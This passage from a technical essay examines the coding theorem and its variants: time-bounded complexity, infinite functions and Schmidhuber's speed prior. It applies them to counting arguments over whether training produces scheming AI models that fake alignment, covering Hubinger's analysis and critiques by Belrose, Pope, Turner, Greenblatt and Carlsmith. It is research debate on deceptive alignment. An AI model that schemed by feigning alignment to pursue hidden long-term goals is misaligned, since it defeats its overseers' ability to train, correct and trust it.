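The constant also depends on programs marking their own end. *The Coding Theorem* notes that for plain Kolmogorov complexity, which drops this requirement, the result holds only up to a logarithmic error. This error grows as outputs become more complex, so no single constant would cover all of them.

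### Why the short program can be useless in practice

The program from the proof may take an enormous time to run. In the example, the decoder can't print x until enough of the 2^20 programs have halted to bring the total to 2^(−80), and some of them may be extremely slow. One of Bédard's exercises is to show that the longest running time of any halting program of up to n bits grows faster than every computable function of n, so no such function bounds the wait.

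Even if all 2^20 of the original 100-bit programs printed x within a second, the decoder would take far longer, because it would have to find them among the other programs. It can't skip programs for other outputs, since their reservations determine which codewords are still free. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, so a decoder that tried a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them once.

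The short program shows that x has low complexity in the technical sense, but it doesn't necessarily describe x in a useful way. The decoder's codeword is short because x has a high total probability, whereas a program for a million zeros is short because it exploits an obvious pattern. The codeword works like an address in a huge table that the decoder has to rebuild each time. A faster short program may exist, but the proof doesn't supply one. As *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) points out, the proof relies crucially on unlimited running time, and it is unclear how to extend it to programs with a time limit.

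### Counting symmetries

Banerjee proves a version of the theorem for a different kind of description. He defines a symmetry as a computable rule that sends each finite binary string to a finite binary string, with exactly one string sent to each. If x is the only string that a symmetry sends to itself, a program for that symmetry singles out x, just as a program that prints x does. One can then ask how likely random coin flips are to produce a program for such a symmetry.

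Banerjee shows that −log2 of this probability equals K(x) up to a constant, provided that some computable method can construct a suitable symmetry for any given x. When all computable symmetries are allowed, one such method leaves x in place and flips the last bit of nearly every other string. The two exceptions are the empty string, which has no last bit, and the string that differs from x only in its last bit. The method swaps these two.

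The proof translates programs in both directions. Adding instructions for constructing a symmetry turns a program that prints x into a program for that symmetry. The reverse translation adds instructions to test strings until it finds one that the symmetry leaves in place, then prints it. Each translation adds a fixed number of bits and sends different programs to different programs, so it changes the total weight for x by at most a constant factor. Trejo, Kreinovich and Longpré had already established the equality between the shortest descriptions in 2000, as Banerjee acknowledges. Banerjee adds the statement about probabilities, which gives a reason to think that the ranking of outputs doesn't depend on counting programs that print them.

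His version also shows where the proof of the hard half can fail. Suppose only some symmetries are allowed and no computable method constructs suitable ones. A program can check that a symmetry leaves x in place, and it can search for another string that the symmetry also leaves in place. If there is no other such string, the symmetry belongs in the total for x, but the program can't confirm this because the search never ends. The procedure for reserving codewords needs that confirmation, which in the ordinary case comes when a program halts and prints x.

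A high probability still guarantees that x has a short ordinary program, because the translation from symmetries to printing programs always works. But it may not guarantee that any of the allowed symmetries has a short program. Banerjee leaves open whether a set with a large total probability must contain a simple member in this setting.

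## Functions, unfinished outputs and time limits

In the proof of the coding theorem, a procedure adds a program's weight to the total for x once the program has printed x and halted. This requires a finite output, a program that halts, and no limit on how long the procedure can run. The file that holds a trained model meets these conditions. But two files with different parameters can give the same output for every input, and someone who asks whether a model schemes cares about what it does, not how its file is arranged. It may therefore make more sense to count programs for a function from inputs to outputs, which can have infinitely many inputs.

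### Functions as tables

Over a finite set of inputs, a function is a table. If the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the function that outputs 1 when the two bits differ has the table 0110. Adding a fixed prefix to any program for the function gives a program that prints the table by running the original on each input in turn. Adding another prefix to a program for the table gives a program that computes the function by looking up single entries. As with Banerjee's symmetries, the two translations change the total weight by at most a constant factor and the shortest length by at most a constant number of bits. The coding theorem for strings therefore applies to the function too. The prefixes have to specify the set of inputs, but this takes few bits, e.g. 39 plus a constant for the set of all million-bit strings.

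The table can be too large for anyone to write out. A language model that reads exactly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. The theorem allows this because it sets no limit on the length of an output.

With infinitely many inputs, the proof fails at the step that adds up the weights. Suppose two programs agree on the first million inputs. The procedure can't add both their weights to the same function's total, because the programs may disagree on the next input, or one of them may never produce an output. No finite check can rule this out, so the procedure has no point at which it can raise a total and reserve a shorter codeword.

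*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the coding theorem as extending to discrete functions by direct analogy. This is correct for finite tables, and for infinite functions if each one appears only once in a computable list and the probabilities are assigned to the entries of that list. The extension doesn't follow when many programs compute the same infinite function and their weights are added up.

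### Programs that enumerate sets

A weaker bound holds for infinite functions. A program can run forever, listing a function's input–output pairs one by one so that every pair eventually appears. The function can then be computed at any input by waiting for the pair with that input. Results about programs that enumerate sets therefore also apply to functions, though translating between the two makes programs slightly longer.

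A program enumerates a set of natural numbers if the numbers it ever writes are exactly the members of the set. Even a finite set, enumerated this way, is harder to deal with than a finite string. A program that has written 2 and 5 may write 9 a year later, so in general nobody can tell whether it enumerates {2, 5}.

De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved that a machine fed coin flips has a positive chance of enumerating a set only if some ordinary program enumerates it. Their argument didn't limit the length of that program, but in the 1970s Robert Solovay showed that if the chance is 2^(−k), the shortest program has at most about 3k bits. Nikolai Vereshchagin later reduced the factor from 3 to 2 for finite sets, and Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov extended this to all sets in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (2023). Each bound also has a term that grows only with the logarithm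 of k.

The new proof shows that infinite sets are no worse than finite ones. It tracks all programs of up to l bits and all the runs that coin flips can produce on a random machine. A second random machine copies these runs with a delay. When the original runs have moved past a finite set F and enough of the delayed copies could stop there, the second machine pauses those copies at F. If one of the short programs later reaches exactly F, the machine resumes the copies.

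Suppose a run enumerates an infinite set S. If the machine releases its delayed copy infinitely often, some short program must cause infinitely many of the releases, because there are only finitely many short programs. That program reaches larger and larger parts of S, so it enumerates S. If the machine instead holds the copy permanently at some F, then F is a finite part of S that has a high probability but no program of up to l bits.

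The best possible factor lies somewhere between 1 and 2. Solovay's method depends on winning a combinatorial game, and a lower bound for that game shows that the method cannot give a factor below 2. Shekhovtsov and colleagues relate the factor to a different game, "Cats versus Ants", for which only a trivial lower bound is known.

A factor of 2 is much worse than an additive constant, because the possible gap grows with the complexity of the set. Suppose a program chosen by coin flips enumerates one set with probability 2^(−1,000) and another with probability 2^(−1,500). The first set is far more probable, but the bound allows its shortest program to be about 2,000 bits long, while the second set might have a program of about 1,500 bits. So if a schemer is an infinite function, a high program count is weaker evidence that it is simple. This problem doesn't arise for a model with a maximum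 input length, because its table of inputs and outputs is finite.

### Outputs that never end

Some programs write a string bit by bit and never halt. Gács writes M(x) for the probability that the output of such a program, chosen by coin flips, begins with x. The ratio M(xy)/M(x) estimates the chance that y follows x. In one of his examples, the digits of π alternate with random digits. As the sequence gets longer, the estimate approaches 1 for the correct digit of π and 0.1 for each possible random digit.

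These probabilities overlap because an output that begins with 0110 also begins with 011, 01 and 0. The values of M(x) for all strings therefore add up to infinity, and separate codewords for all of them would not fit on the line from 0 to 1. One can try to put the codewords for longer strings inside the intervals for their beginnings, but the estimates of M(x) rise in an unpredictable order, so space reserved early can turn out to be in the wrong place. Gács proved in 1983 that no construction avoids this completely, and that the shortest program whose output begins with x can be longer than −log2 M(x) by more than any fixed number of bits.

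The gap can grow only slowly, though. Different strings of the same length n can't begin the same output, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. A decoder that knows n can therefore carry out the ordinary procedure for strings of that length alone. If the program states n and then gives the codeword, we get

K(x) ≤ −log2 M(x) + K(n) + a constant.

This program prints x and halts, so the same limit holds for the shortest program whose output begins with x. The simple code used earlier needs only 59 bits for n, even for a string of a billion bits.

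*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also covers machines that can revise their output. If revisions can only move the output later in alphabetical order, an object's probability is still 2^(−L) times a small correction factor, where L is the length of its shortest program. For machines that can revise more freely, the paper proves only that objects without very short descriptions are very improbable, provided a program can approximate the probabilities.

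### Side information

The coding theorem has a general version in which the decoder receives side information y, as it receives n in the argument about strings of length n. Ruffini defines m(x|y) as the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x when given y, and K(x|y) as the length of the shortest such program. The programs need to be self-delimiting only for each y separately. The proof is the same as before, except that the decoder also reads y. The theorem's constant depends on neither x nor y.

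Vitányi proved that the coding theorem fails for the usual definition of conditional probability, which divides the probability of the pair (x, y) by the total probability of all pairs with y in second place. It fails because −log2 of this ratio equals, up to a constant, the length of the shortest program for x given both y and the number K(y). Someone who has only y generally can't compute K(y), so the ratio can make x look easier to produce from y alone than it is.

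Suppose x is the number K(y). The ratio is then never below some fixed positive value, because a program that receives K(y) only has to copy it. But for some y, a program that receives only y needs a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of y's length. If y has a million bits, the loss is at most about 20 bits plus a constant. Vitányi's theorem describes the loss as growing with the length of y, but his proof supports only growth with the logarithm of that length. To compare models given their training data, one should therefore count programs that receive the data, because dividing probabilities can give a slightly different ranking.

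### Time limits

A time limit is a bigger problem for the coding theorem. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The easy half of the theorem still holds, because a short program leaves the same number of bits unread whether it is fast or slow. The hard half is in doubt, because its decoder has to run an enormous number of other programs first.

Work on this question usually starts with a sampler, a fast randomised algorithm that outputs x with some probability δ. One such sampler feeds random bits to a universal machine and stops it after t steps, which gives the time-bounded universal distribution in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026). The ideal result would be that x always has a fast program of about log2(1/δ) bits.

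Levin proved in 1986 that the coding theorem holds under time limits if one can quickly compute the total probability of all strings up to x in alphabetical order (recounted in Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, 2024, *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*). Each string then has its own interval between 0 and 1, with length equal to its probability. If x has probability δ, about log2(1/δ) bits are enough to mark a point in its interval, and the decoder finds the interval containing that point by repeatedly halving the range of candidate strings. But a sampler may be fast even if nobody knows a fast way to compute these totals.

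Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow obtained the ideal result for all fast samplers in 2009, under an unproved assumption. They showed that x has a program of log2(1/δ) + O(log n) bits that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is limited by some fixed power of n. According to the survey *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, the assumption is that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, even if the circuits can call on a solver for certain other hard problems. Proving this seems far beyond current techniques, according to the survey, and strong assumptions of this sort could even be false.

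### Charging for time

The assumption is unnecessary if programs can be randomised and are scored partly on their running time. In *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lu, Oliveira and Zimand score a program by its length plus log2 of its running time, and require it to print x with probability at least 2/3. They prove that x has a program with a score of at most 2 log2(1/δ), plus terms of order log n and (log log(1/δ))^2.

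The factor of 2 arises because the decoder runs the sampler about 1/δ times, which produces a list of candidates that probably includes x, and then uses a codeword of about log2(1/δ) bits to pick x out. The codeword adds about log2(1/δ) to the score, and the running time adds about the same amount. If δ is 2^(−80), the score is about 160 plus the smaller terms. The decoder needs about 2^80 runs of the sampler, which would take 38 million years at a billion runs per second. So the theorem gives x a good score without giving it a program that is fast enough to be practical.

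Lu and colleagues also show that no method that finds the codeword quickly can improve on the factor of 2, if breaking some pseudorandom generators takes almost as much work as trying every seed. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random to fast algorithms. If a good program only has to exist and need not be found quickly, the factor falls to 1 under another unproved assumption about circuits.

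### Shared random bits

In 2022 Goldberg, Kabanets, Lu and Oliveira introduced probabilistic complexity, a measure for which the ideal bound holds without any assumption. The program receives a long random string w, which doesn't count toward its length. The complexity of x is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all w, some k-bit program prints x from w within t steps. Lu and colleagues proved that this complexity is at most log2(1/δ) + O(log T), where T is the sampler's running time and t is a fixed power of T.

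*Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) outlines the proof. The string w defines a function that turns a short index into a full set of random bits for the sampler. An 82-bit index can select any of 2^82 sets, and each makes the sampler print x with probability δ, which is again 2^(−80). If the sets were independent, the chance that none of them would make the sampler print x would be about e^(−4), or 2%. The decoder then needs only the right index and one run of the sampler to recover x.

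But a different w usually requires a different index, so this doesn't give x a single short program. An ordinary program would have to include w, which can have as many bits as the time limit has steps. Hirahara and colleagues call the measure somewhat artificial for data compression, although it is essentially −log2 of the time-bounded universal probability. The equation between probability and length therefore still holds under a time limit, but only if the random bits aren't counted in the length.

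The paper on quantum samplers proves a coding theorem for them with codewords of optimal length. It conjectures but does not prove that the decoder can run in polynomial time however small δ is.

### A single fast program

Goldberg and colleagues report that no optimal coding theorem is known for all fast samplers, where a sampler is a fixed randomised program with a fixed time limit. Hirahara and colleagues proved that if the program also receives side information, a coding theorem for typical samples holds exactly when one-way functions don't exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on them, which is a reason to expect the theorem to fail when there is side information.

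Suppose f is such a function and gives a different output for every input. We draw x at random and let y = f(x). Given y, the probability of x is 1, so the theorem would imply that a fast program of O(log n) bits finds x from y. Anyone could then invert f quickly, because there are few enough programs of that length to try them all. This conditional probability is a ratio of the kind that Vitányi ruled out. Using the ratio adds at most a logarithmic number of bits to the bound when there is no time limit, but with a time limit the ratio can be high even when finding x from y is as hard as breaking a code.

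*Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira, 2026) shows why progress has been so hard for programs without random bits. Hu, Lu and Oliveira again score a program by its length plus log2 of its running time, but they replace the log2(1/δ) bound with (n/δ)^ε, where ε can be any positive number, and require it only for infinitely many n. Even this weaker statement is equivalent to EXP ≠ BPP, the unproved conjecture that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomised algorithm.

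They also consider samplers that print the same n-bit string almost every time. Proving that such a string's score is below n by more than a multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, would also prove EXP ≠ BPP. The sampler is short, but this doesn't immediately give a short description of the string, because one must remove the sampler's random bits without spending too much time or storing them in the program.

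None of this refutes a coding theorem for fast deterministic programs. Under standard assumptions about replacing random bits with pseudorandom ones, the deterministic, randomised and probabilistic measures with a fixed time limit agree up to O(log n), if the running time can increase polynomially. If many fast programs produced the same output, there would then be a short program that also produced it, more slowly but still in polynomial time.

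The loss could still be large enough to cancel a 20-bit difference between a schemer and an aligned model. For a sampler that takes 10^24 steps, log2 T is about 80, and the bound multiplies this by an unspecified constant.

### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* introduces, builds running time into the probabilities themselves. It starts from a schedule that runs programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of up to i bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. The speed prior is

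S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) S_i(x),

where the sum runs over the phases i = 1, 2, 3, …, and S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs whose output begins with x by the end of their time in phase i.

Because the programs are self-delimiting, phase i takes at most about 2^i steps in total. Anything the schedule can't produce within t steps gets its weight only from later phases, whose combined weight is about 1/t. Schmidhuber adopts this as a postulate: everything that takes longer than t to compute should have a combined probability of 1/t. Applied to the universe as a whole, the postulate implies that the universe has at most a 2^(−n) chance of lasting 2^n times as long as it already has.

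A program of k bits that needs t steps first succeeds in about phase k + log2 t. Summing over that phase and all later ones gives the program a weight of about 2^(−2k)/t. Each extra bit therefore divides the weight by four, with one halving for the additional coin flip and another for the shorter time allowance. Doubling the running time halves the weight.

This changes which programs contribute most. The earlier output has 2^20 programs of 100 bits. If each needs 2^30 steps, or about a second at a billion steps per second, together they contribute about 2^(20−200−30) = 2^(−210). The decoder from the coding theorem gives a program of 81 bits plus a prefix, but if that program has to try all 2^100 strings of 100 bits, it contributes no more than about 2^(−162−100) = 2^(−262). The original programs then contribute at least 2^52 times as much, even though the decoder's program is shorter on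 a machine with a short prefix.

If scheming takes twice as much computation as pursuing the intended goal, the speed prior halves a schemer's weight, but this would be more than offset if the schemer's program were one bit shorter.

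## Counting programs for schemers and for aligned models

Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses a count of models to argue that schemers are simple. Hubinger measures simplicity by the number of bits it takes to pick a model out of the space of all possible models, and estimates that number "by doing a counting argument". The more models of a given kind there are, the fewer bits it should take to pick one. He assumes that training has become demanding enough that every surviving model understands exactly what its trainers want, so the models can't be told apart by their scores.

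Hubinger sorts them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows the Bible to stay out of hell. Christs and Luthers correspond to aligned models, and Pascals to schemers.

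Hubinger counts only one Christ, because only one set of values is exactly God's. He counts several Luthers, because a Luther could follow any of several different but equivalent Bibles. He counts far more Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal, provided he expects punishment for disobedience. Hubinger infers that specifying a Pascal probably means fixing fewer bits.

A more concrete version of the argument divides each model into a world model, a search procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. All three kinds of model need much the same world model and search procedure to do well, so Hubinger compares only their goals. A Christ needs a full description of what the trainers want, a Luther needs a pointer to the right thing in its world model, and a Pascal needs only some long-term goal, such as paperclips. If the trainers' goal becomes more complicated,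 the first two descriptions get longer and the third doesn't. Hubinger is now comparing the simplest member of each class instead of counting members, assuming that the simplest is a good guide to the class as a whole.

An audience member objected that a Pascal should be larger, because it needs both its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that every capable model needs to understand the training process anyway. A Pascal can work out what its trainers want while it runs, which takes extra computation but no extra bits.

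The claim that there is only one Christ is the weak point. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner pointed out that a neural network has internal symmetries, so many parameter settings implement the same aligned model. The same is true of programs, since anyone can add junk to a program without changing what it does. "One Christ" therefore counts goals rather than programs or parameter settings. Hubinger replied that the talk was a high-level explanation and that the underlying argument had never been about counting functions.

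### The addition example

In their February 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope parody counting arguments with one that implies networks should nearly always memorise their training data. Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions that assign one of these sums to each problem. Writing down one such function would take about 179 megabytes.

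The training data contained 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all of these right, but only roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of those functions also gets more than half of the other problems right. Belrose and Pope report that this share is too small for standard software to compute. If training picked a function at random from those that fit the data, the network would almost certainly not learn to add. But networks trained on this task do generalise.

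Networks can also fit their training data without generalising. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks scored almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on new examples. Many of them had parameters close to those that ordinary training finds. In one experiment, the bad networks near the path of ordinary training all scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%, while ordinary training ended at 98.5%.

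### Counting programs that add

Hubinger replies to the parody that padded copies of a short program outnumber the variants of a longer one. Hubinger makes the same point about data points that lie on a straight line. A line has many implementations, even though it may seem to have only one, because every padded copy of the simplest program is another implementation.

The addition example works out the same way. Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, and a program for looking up answers takes 200 bits plus the table of answers. Each answer takes about 14.3 bits, so getting the 992 training problems right fixes about 14,173 bits of the table. The other 99,999,008 answers can be anything. A string that begins with the lookup program and a table that gets the training problems right therefore has about 14,373 fixed bits, while a string that begins with the addition program has only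 1,000. Among strings long enough to hold a whole table, about 2^13,373 times as many begin with the addition program as with the lookup program and such a table.

Belrose and Pope's second parody targets the simplicity argument. In it, a network that overfits should be simpler than one that generalises, because it could do something very simple outside the training data, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function doesn't seem simple. The program count supports this reply. A program that switches has to recognise the training problems, and if the trainers picked 992 of the 100 million problems at random, listing them takes about 17,900 bits that the plain addition program doesn't need.

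Turner agreed with Hubinger that functions were the wrong thing to count, and thought a draft of the essay had made this clearer than the published version. Belrose disagreed with both, and considered reasoning from indifference inappropriate no matter what one counts.

### What generalisation is evidence for

Belrose and Pope also reject the hazy counting argument, because a hazy argument for overfitting would have led to the wrong answer too. Carlsmith accepts that someone who knew nothing about how networks train should have taken overfitting seriously, and sees nothing wrong with that.

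Carlsmith extends the example of Bob and his restaurants. Bob's city, where most restaurants are Chinese, also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Going by the numbers, we would have guessed that Bob went to the cinema last week, but he played golf. Learning this shouldn't make us confident that he avoided Chinese food, unless something about his choice of golf also bears on his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes training favour networks that generalise also makes it favour aligned models.

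The obvious explanation for why trained networks don't overfit is a preference for simplicity, which brings back the question of whether schemers are simple. Both sides of the debate about scheming appeal to the absence of overfitting, and Hubinger even treats it as the main reason to expect scheming. If training favours short programs that account for a lot of data, then a long-term goal plus the ability to work out what the trainers want may be such a program.

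### The formal version

Hubinger's reply also contains a formal argument about schemers. It deliberately assumes that the simplest aligned goal is shorter than the simplest schemer's goal, so that schemers can't win merely because one of them is short. The world model and search procedure are the same in both kinds of model, and the goals have these lengths:

- The simplest aligned goal takes a bits.
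- Any long-term goal needs at least l bits, which make the model care about something in the long term.
- Another b bits determine which long-term goal it is, so a complete schemer's goal takes l + b bits.

Hubinger assumes that l < a < l + b. If, for illustration, l is 1,000 bits, a is 1,500 and b is 10,000, a complete schemer's goal takes l + b = 11,000 bits, more than seven times as many as the aligned goal.

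Let w be the number of bits in the shared parts, and consider all strings of w + 11,000 bits. Every string that qualifies starts with the same w bits, so these strings can differ only in the last 11,000 bits.

| Programs | Bits fixed | Bits free | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aligned program | 1,500 | 9,500 | 2^9,500 |
| One particular schemer | 11,000 | 0 | 1 |
| All schemers together | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2^10,000 |

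The aligned program leaves the last 9,500 of the 11,000 bits unread, so 2^9,500 strings begin with it. A particular schemer uses all 11,000 bits, so only one string encodes it. But the last 10,000 bits of a schemer can take any values, and each choice gives a different schemer. Together, the 2^10,000 schemers outnumber the aligned strings by 2^10,000 / 2^9,500 = 2^500, or about 10^150, to 1.

The result doesn't depend on the length of the strings. Among strings of n bits, where n is at least w + 11,000, the aligned program gets 2^(n−w−a). Each schemer gets 2^(n−w−l−b), and there are 2^b schemers, so together they get

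2^b × 2^(n−w−l−b) = 2^(n−w−l).

Dividing this by the aligned program's count gives 2^(a−l). The number b cancels because each extra bit of detail in a schemer's goal halves the number of strings for any particular schemer but doubles the number of schemers.

Hubinger says that the complexity on the schemers' side is "just l", even though no schemer's program is complete until l + b bits have been read. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the introduction of b confusing and posted a restatement, which Hubinger accepted as equivalent. The number l describes the whole class because it counts the bits that all schemers have in common. The class's combined weight is 2^(−l) times the weight of the shared parts, but no individual schemer in the example has a program of w + 1,000 bits. The assumption that every schemer's goal takes l + b bits may conflict with the coding theorem, so it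 is still unclear whether a class can be this probable when all its members need long programs.

Hubinger himself thinks aligned goals are probably longer, with a greater than l + b. If a were 12,000 in the example, one schemer would outweigh the aligned program by a factor of 2^1,000, and there would be no need to count the others.

### The shared parts

With these numbers the argument has 500 bits to spare. Each of its assumptions can fail to some extent before the conclusion changes.

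Suppose schemers need d bits of machinery that aligned models don't, perhaps for judging when it is safe to stop pretending. All schemers then have l + d bits in common, and their advantage falls to 2^(a−l−d). If d is 500, neither side has an advantage. If d is 600, the aligned program has an advantage of 2^100.

Hubinger's answer to the audience question is a reason to think that d is small. A commenter in a later online discussion added that a random program is unlikely to be capable of long-term planning and effective deception, but that the debate is about powerful AI, which already has these abilities. This argument works for general abilities, but it doesn't rule out a few hundred bits of machinery that only a schemer would use. Nobody has measured how many bits this machinery would take.

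A more basic doubt is whether a model's goal is separable from the rest of it. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate component for the goal, because keeping a system ready to pursue any goal is inefficient. The system has to retain information that is irrelevant to its present goal, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. They also point out that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. One commenter replied that a network trained as a whole could still develop modules, since evolution also optimized whole organisms and they turned out very modular.

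If the parts are entangled, there is no common w to cancel. A schemer whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is staples may then need different search procedures. If they do, choosing the goal bits freely would usually break the program.

### A single aligned goal

Greenblatt mainly doubts Hubinger's implicit assumption that only one goal scores well enough in training without being long-term. There might be many such goals, because a model's world model could represent several things that track reward extremely closely. A model that pursued any of them would try as hard to score well as a schemer would. It might not be exactly aligned, but it could still be safe in practice, for example because it cares only about the near future.

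Suppose v of the 1,500 bits in the aligned goal can vary without making the model a schemer or lowering its score. The resulting non-schemers share only 1,500 − v fixed bits. If v is 600, that is 900 fixed bits, compared with 1,000 for schemers, so the non-schemers outweigh the schemers by a factor of 2^100. A large class of slightly wrong but harmless models would therefore make schemers improbable, even if schemers outweighed perfectly aligned models by a factor of 2^500.

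Hubinger agreed that the argument makes this assumption, but explained that it was meant to show that a counting argument for scheming can be both valid and consistent with how networks generalise, and that the simplest possible model was enough for that. The example does show this, but it can't also be evidence that schemers are the bigger class, because letting the goal vary on only one side settles in advance which class is bigger.

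### The free bits

The calculation also requires every setting of the last 10,000 bits to produce a working schemer. Each setting has to describe a goal that the search procedure can pursue and that power would help achieve. The model must then conclude that it should do what training rewards, and do it well enough to get a high score.

If only one setting in 2^u works, the advantage shrinks by a factor of 2^u. If one setting in 10^100 worked, schemers would still be ahead by about 2^168. But the advantage disappears once just 500 of the 10,000 bits need particular values. Spelling out goals in English would more than wipe out the advantage, because random letters almost never form a sentence. A code in which every string of bits names a workable goal would preserve it, but the model would need a decoder, whose length must be added to l if the shared world model doesn't already contain one.

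Belrose and Pope describe a system that has a search procedure and a goal but doesn't scheme. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for several plans, and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considered more plans, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but it wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. If most of the free settings produced systems like this one, those systems would not count as schemers, and many would score too badly to survive training.

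The three corrections add up. With all of them, schemers outweigh non-schemers by

2^(a − l − d − v − u).

If schemers need 200 bits of extra machinery, 200 of the non-schemers' bits can vary, and one setting in 2^150 works, the corrections total 550 bits and non-schemers outnumber schemers by a factor of 2^50. None of these corrections is implausibly large in a system with billions of parameters. But they are no better established than the 500 bits they offset, because the values of l, a and b were also invented.

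Hubinger and Turner disagreed about whether the symbols help. Hubinger compared formalism to a proof-checker, which checks whether an argument is valid but not whether its assumptions are true. Turner thought the symbols only gave a rigorous look to loose intuitions, including the idea that a network divides into such parts, and made the argument harder to criticise. The symbols do at least let us state how far an assumption can fail. But they provide no values for a and l, and the sign of a − l determines the conclusion even when all the other assumptions hold.

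### Counting or simplicity

After reading Greenblatt's comment, Turner concluded that Hubinger had given "a simplicity argument without any counting involved" and an empirical claim that training is more likely to find a goal with a shorter description. Turner's complaint is understandable, because the final comparison is between 1,000 and 1,500 bits, and the number of schemers has cancelled out.

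The commenter who defended the assumption about planning abilities called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". There are many possible goals, and helpfulness is only one of them. Likewise, an instruction that consists only of "the goal is" is shorter than one that also names helpfulness. The machine running the shorter instruction uses whatever bits come next in memory as its goal. In Hubinger's notation, the unfinished instruction is the l bits and the contents of memory are the b bits.

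For a class of this kind, counting strings and counting fixed bits are the same calculation. Schemers get 2^10,000 strings and the aligned program gets 2^9,500, which is equivalent to saying that schemers fix 1,000 bits and the aligned program fixes 1,500. Counting is still needed when simplicity supplies the weights, because the total weight is the number of cases multiplied by the weight of each. Leaving aside the shared parts, there are 2^10,000 schemers, each with a weight of 2^(−11,000), so their total weight is 2^(−1,000).

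Turner is right about the version that Hubinger finds most plausible. If a is greater than l + b, the shortest schemer's program is shorter than the aligned one, so it is more probable even without counting the other schemers. The complaint doesn't fit the case where a lies between l and l + b. There the aligned program is more probable than any particular schemer, and schemers are more probable as a class only because there are so many of them. Calling this a simplicity argument is harmless as long as "simple" describes the class, but misleading if it suggests that training would favor a particular schemer because that schemer is simple.

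Belrose raised a different problem when Hubinger said that the argument had always been about parameter settings. Belrose wrote that it is at least clear why someone might think there are more schemers than saints among functions, but that the claim that there are more parameter settings for scheming is empirical and could easily be false. The same applies to programs. A wide choice of goals doesn't by itself show that schemers have more programs, because the padded copies of a single aligned program can outnumber all the scheming programs. In the example, they would if a were below 1,000.

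### The cost of extra thinking

Coin-flip weights ignore running time, and scheming takes more computation than pursuing the intended goal directly. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes this extra computation as the one clear disadvantage schemers have. An aligned model already has the goal it should act on, while a schemer has to reason from its own goal that satisfying its trainers now will advance that goal later, and then work out what would satisfy them.

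Hubinger doubts that this will prevent scheming, because a strong preference for fast algorithms seems to make models worse. Developers build larger models to allow more computation, and larger models often learn simpler solutions that take longer to run. Hubinger also shows results for language models of different sizes trained on a translation task. The smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data, so choosing the model that fits the data with the least computation would have meant choosing the worst one. Performance improved again at larger sizes.

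That is good evidence against selecting the smallest network that works, but weaker evidence about a few extra steps of reasoning inside a network of fixed size. Hubinger notes that size usually acts as a hard limit on computation. A schemer that fits within the limit is then not penalized for its extra steps, unless they use capacity that would have earned a higher score elsewhere. Hubinger also considers a preference for low average computation across inputs. This might discourage deceptive reasoning on easy inputs, where there is a shorter way to the answer, but not on inputs that already require a lot of reasoning.

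Carlsmith considers the schemer's extra thinking more important than any reduction in program length from a simpler goal. Whether this is right depends on how much shorter the simpler goal makes the program. If we divide each program's coin-flip weight by the number of steps it takes, a schemer that takes a thousand times as long loses only about ten bits. To cancel a 500-bit advantage, schemers would have to take 2^500 times as long. But if the simpler goal shortens the program by only a bit or two, the extra thinking could easily matter more.

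Schmidhuber's speed prior changes the result much more, because it divides a program's weight by four instead of two for every bit, not because of the schemers' extra thinking. If we leave out the shared parts and the running time, the aligned program in the example weighs 2^(−3,000). Each schemer weighs 2^(−22,000), and all 2^10,000 of them together weigh 2^(−12,000). The aligned program now outweighs them by a factor of 2^9,000.

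The number b no longer cancels, because each extra bit in a schemer's goal still doubles the number of schemers but divides the weight of each by four. Under this prior, schemers as a class outweigh the intended goal only if 2l + b is less than 2a. This matters for Hubinger's argument because Hubinger says the right prior for such arguments is the most realistic one people can reason about, and gives a speed prior as an example. If l is 1,000 and b is 10,000, the intended goal would have to take more than 6,000 bits, rather than more than 1,000, for schemers to outweigh it.

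## When a large class has a simple member

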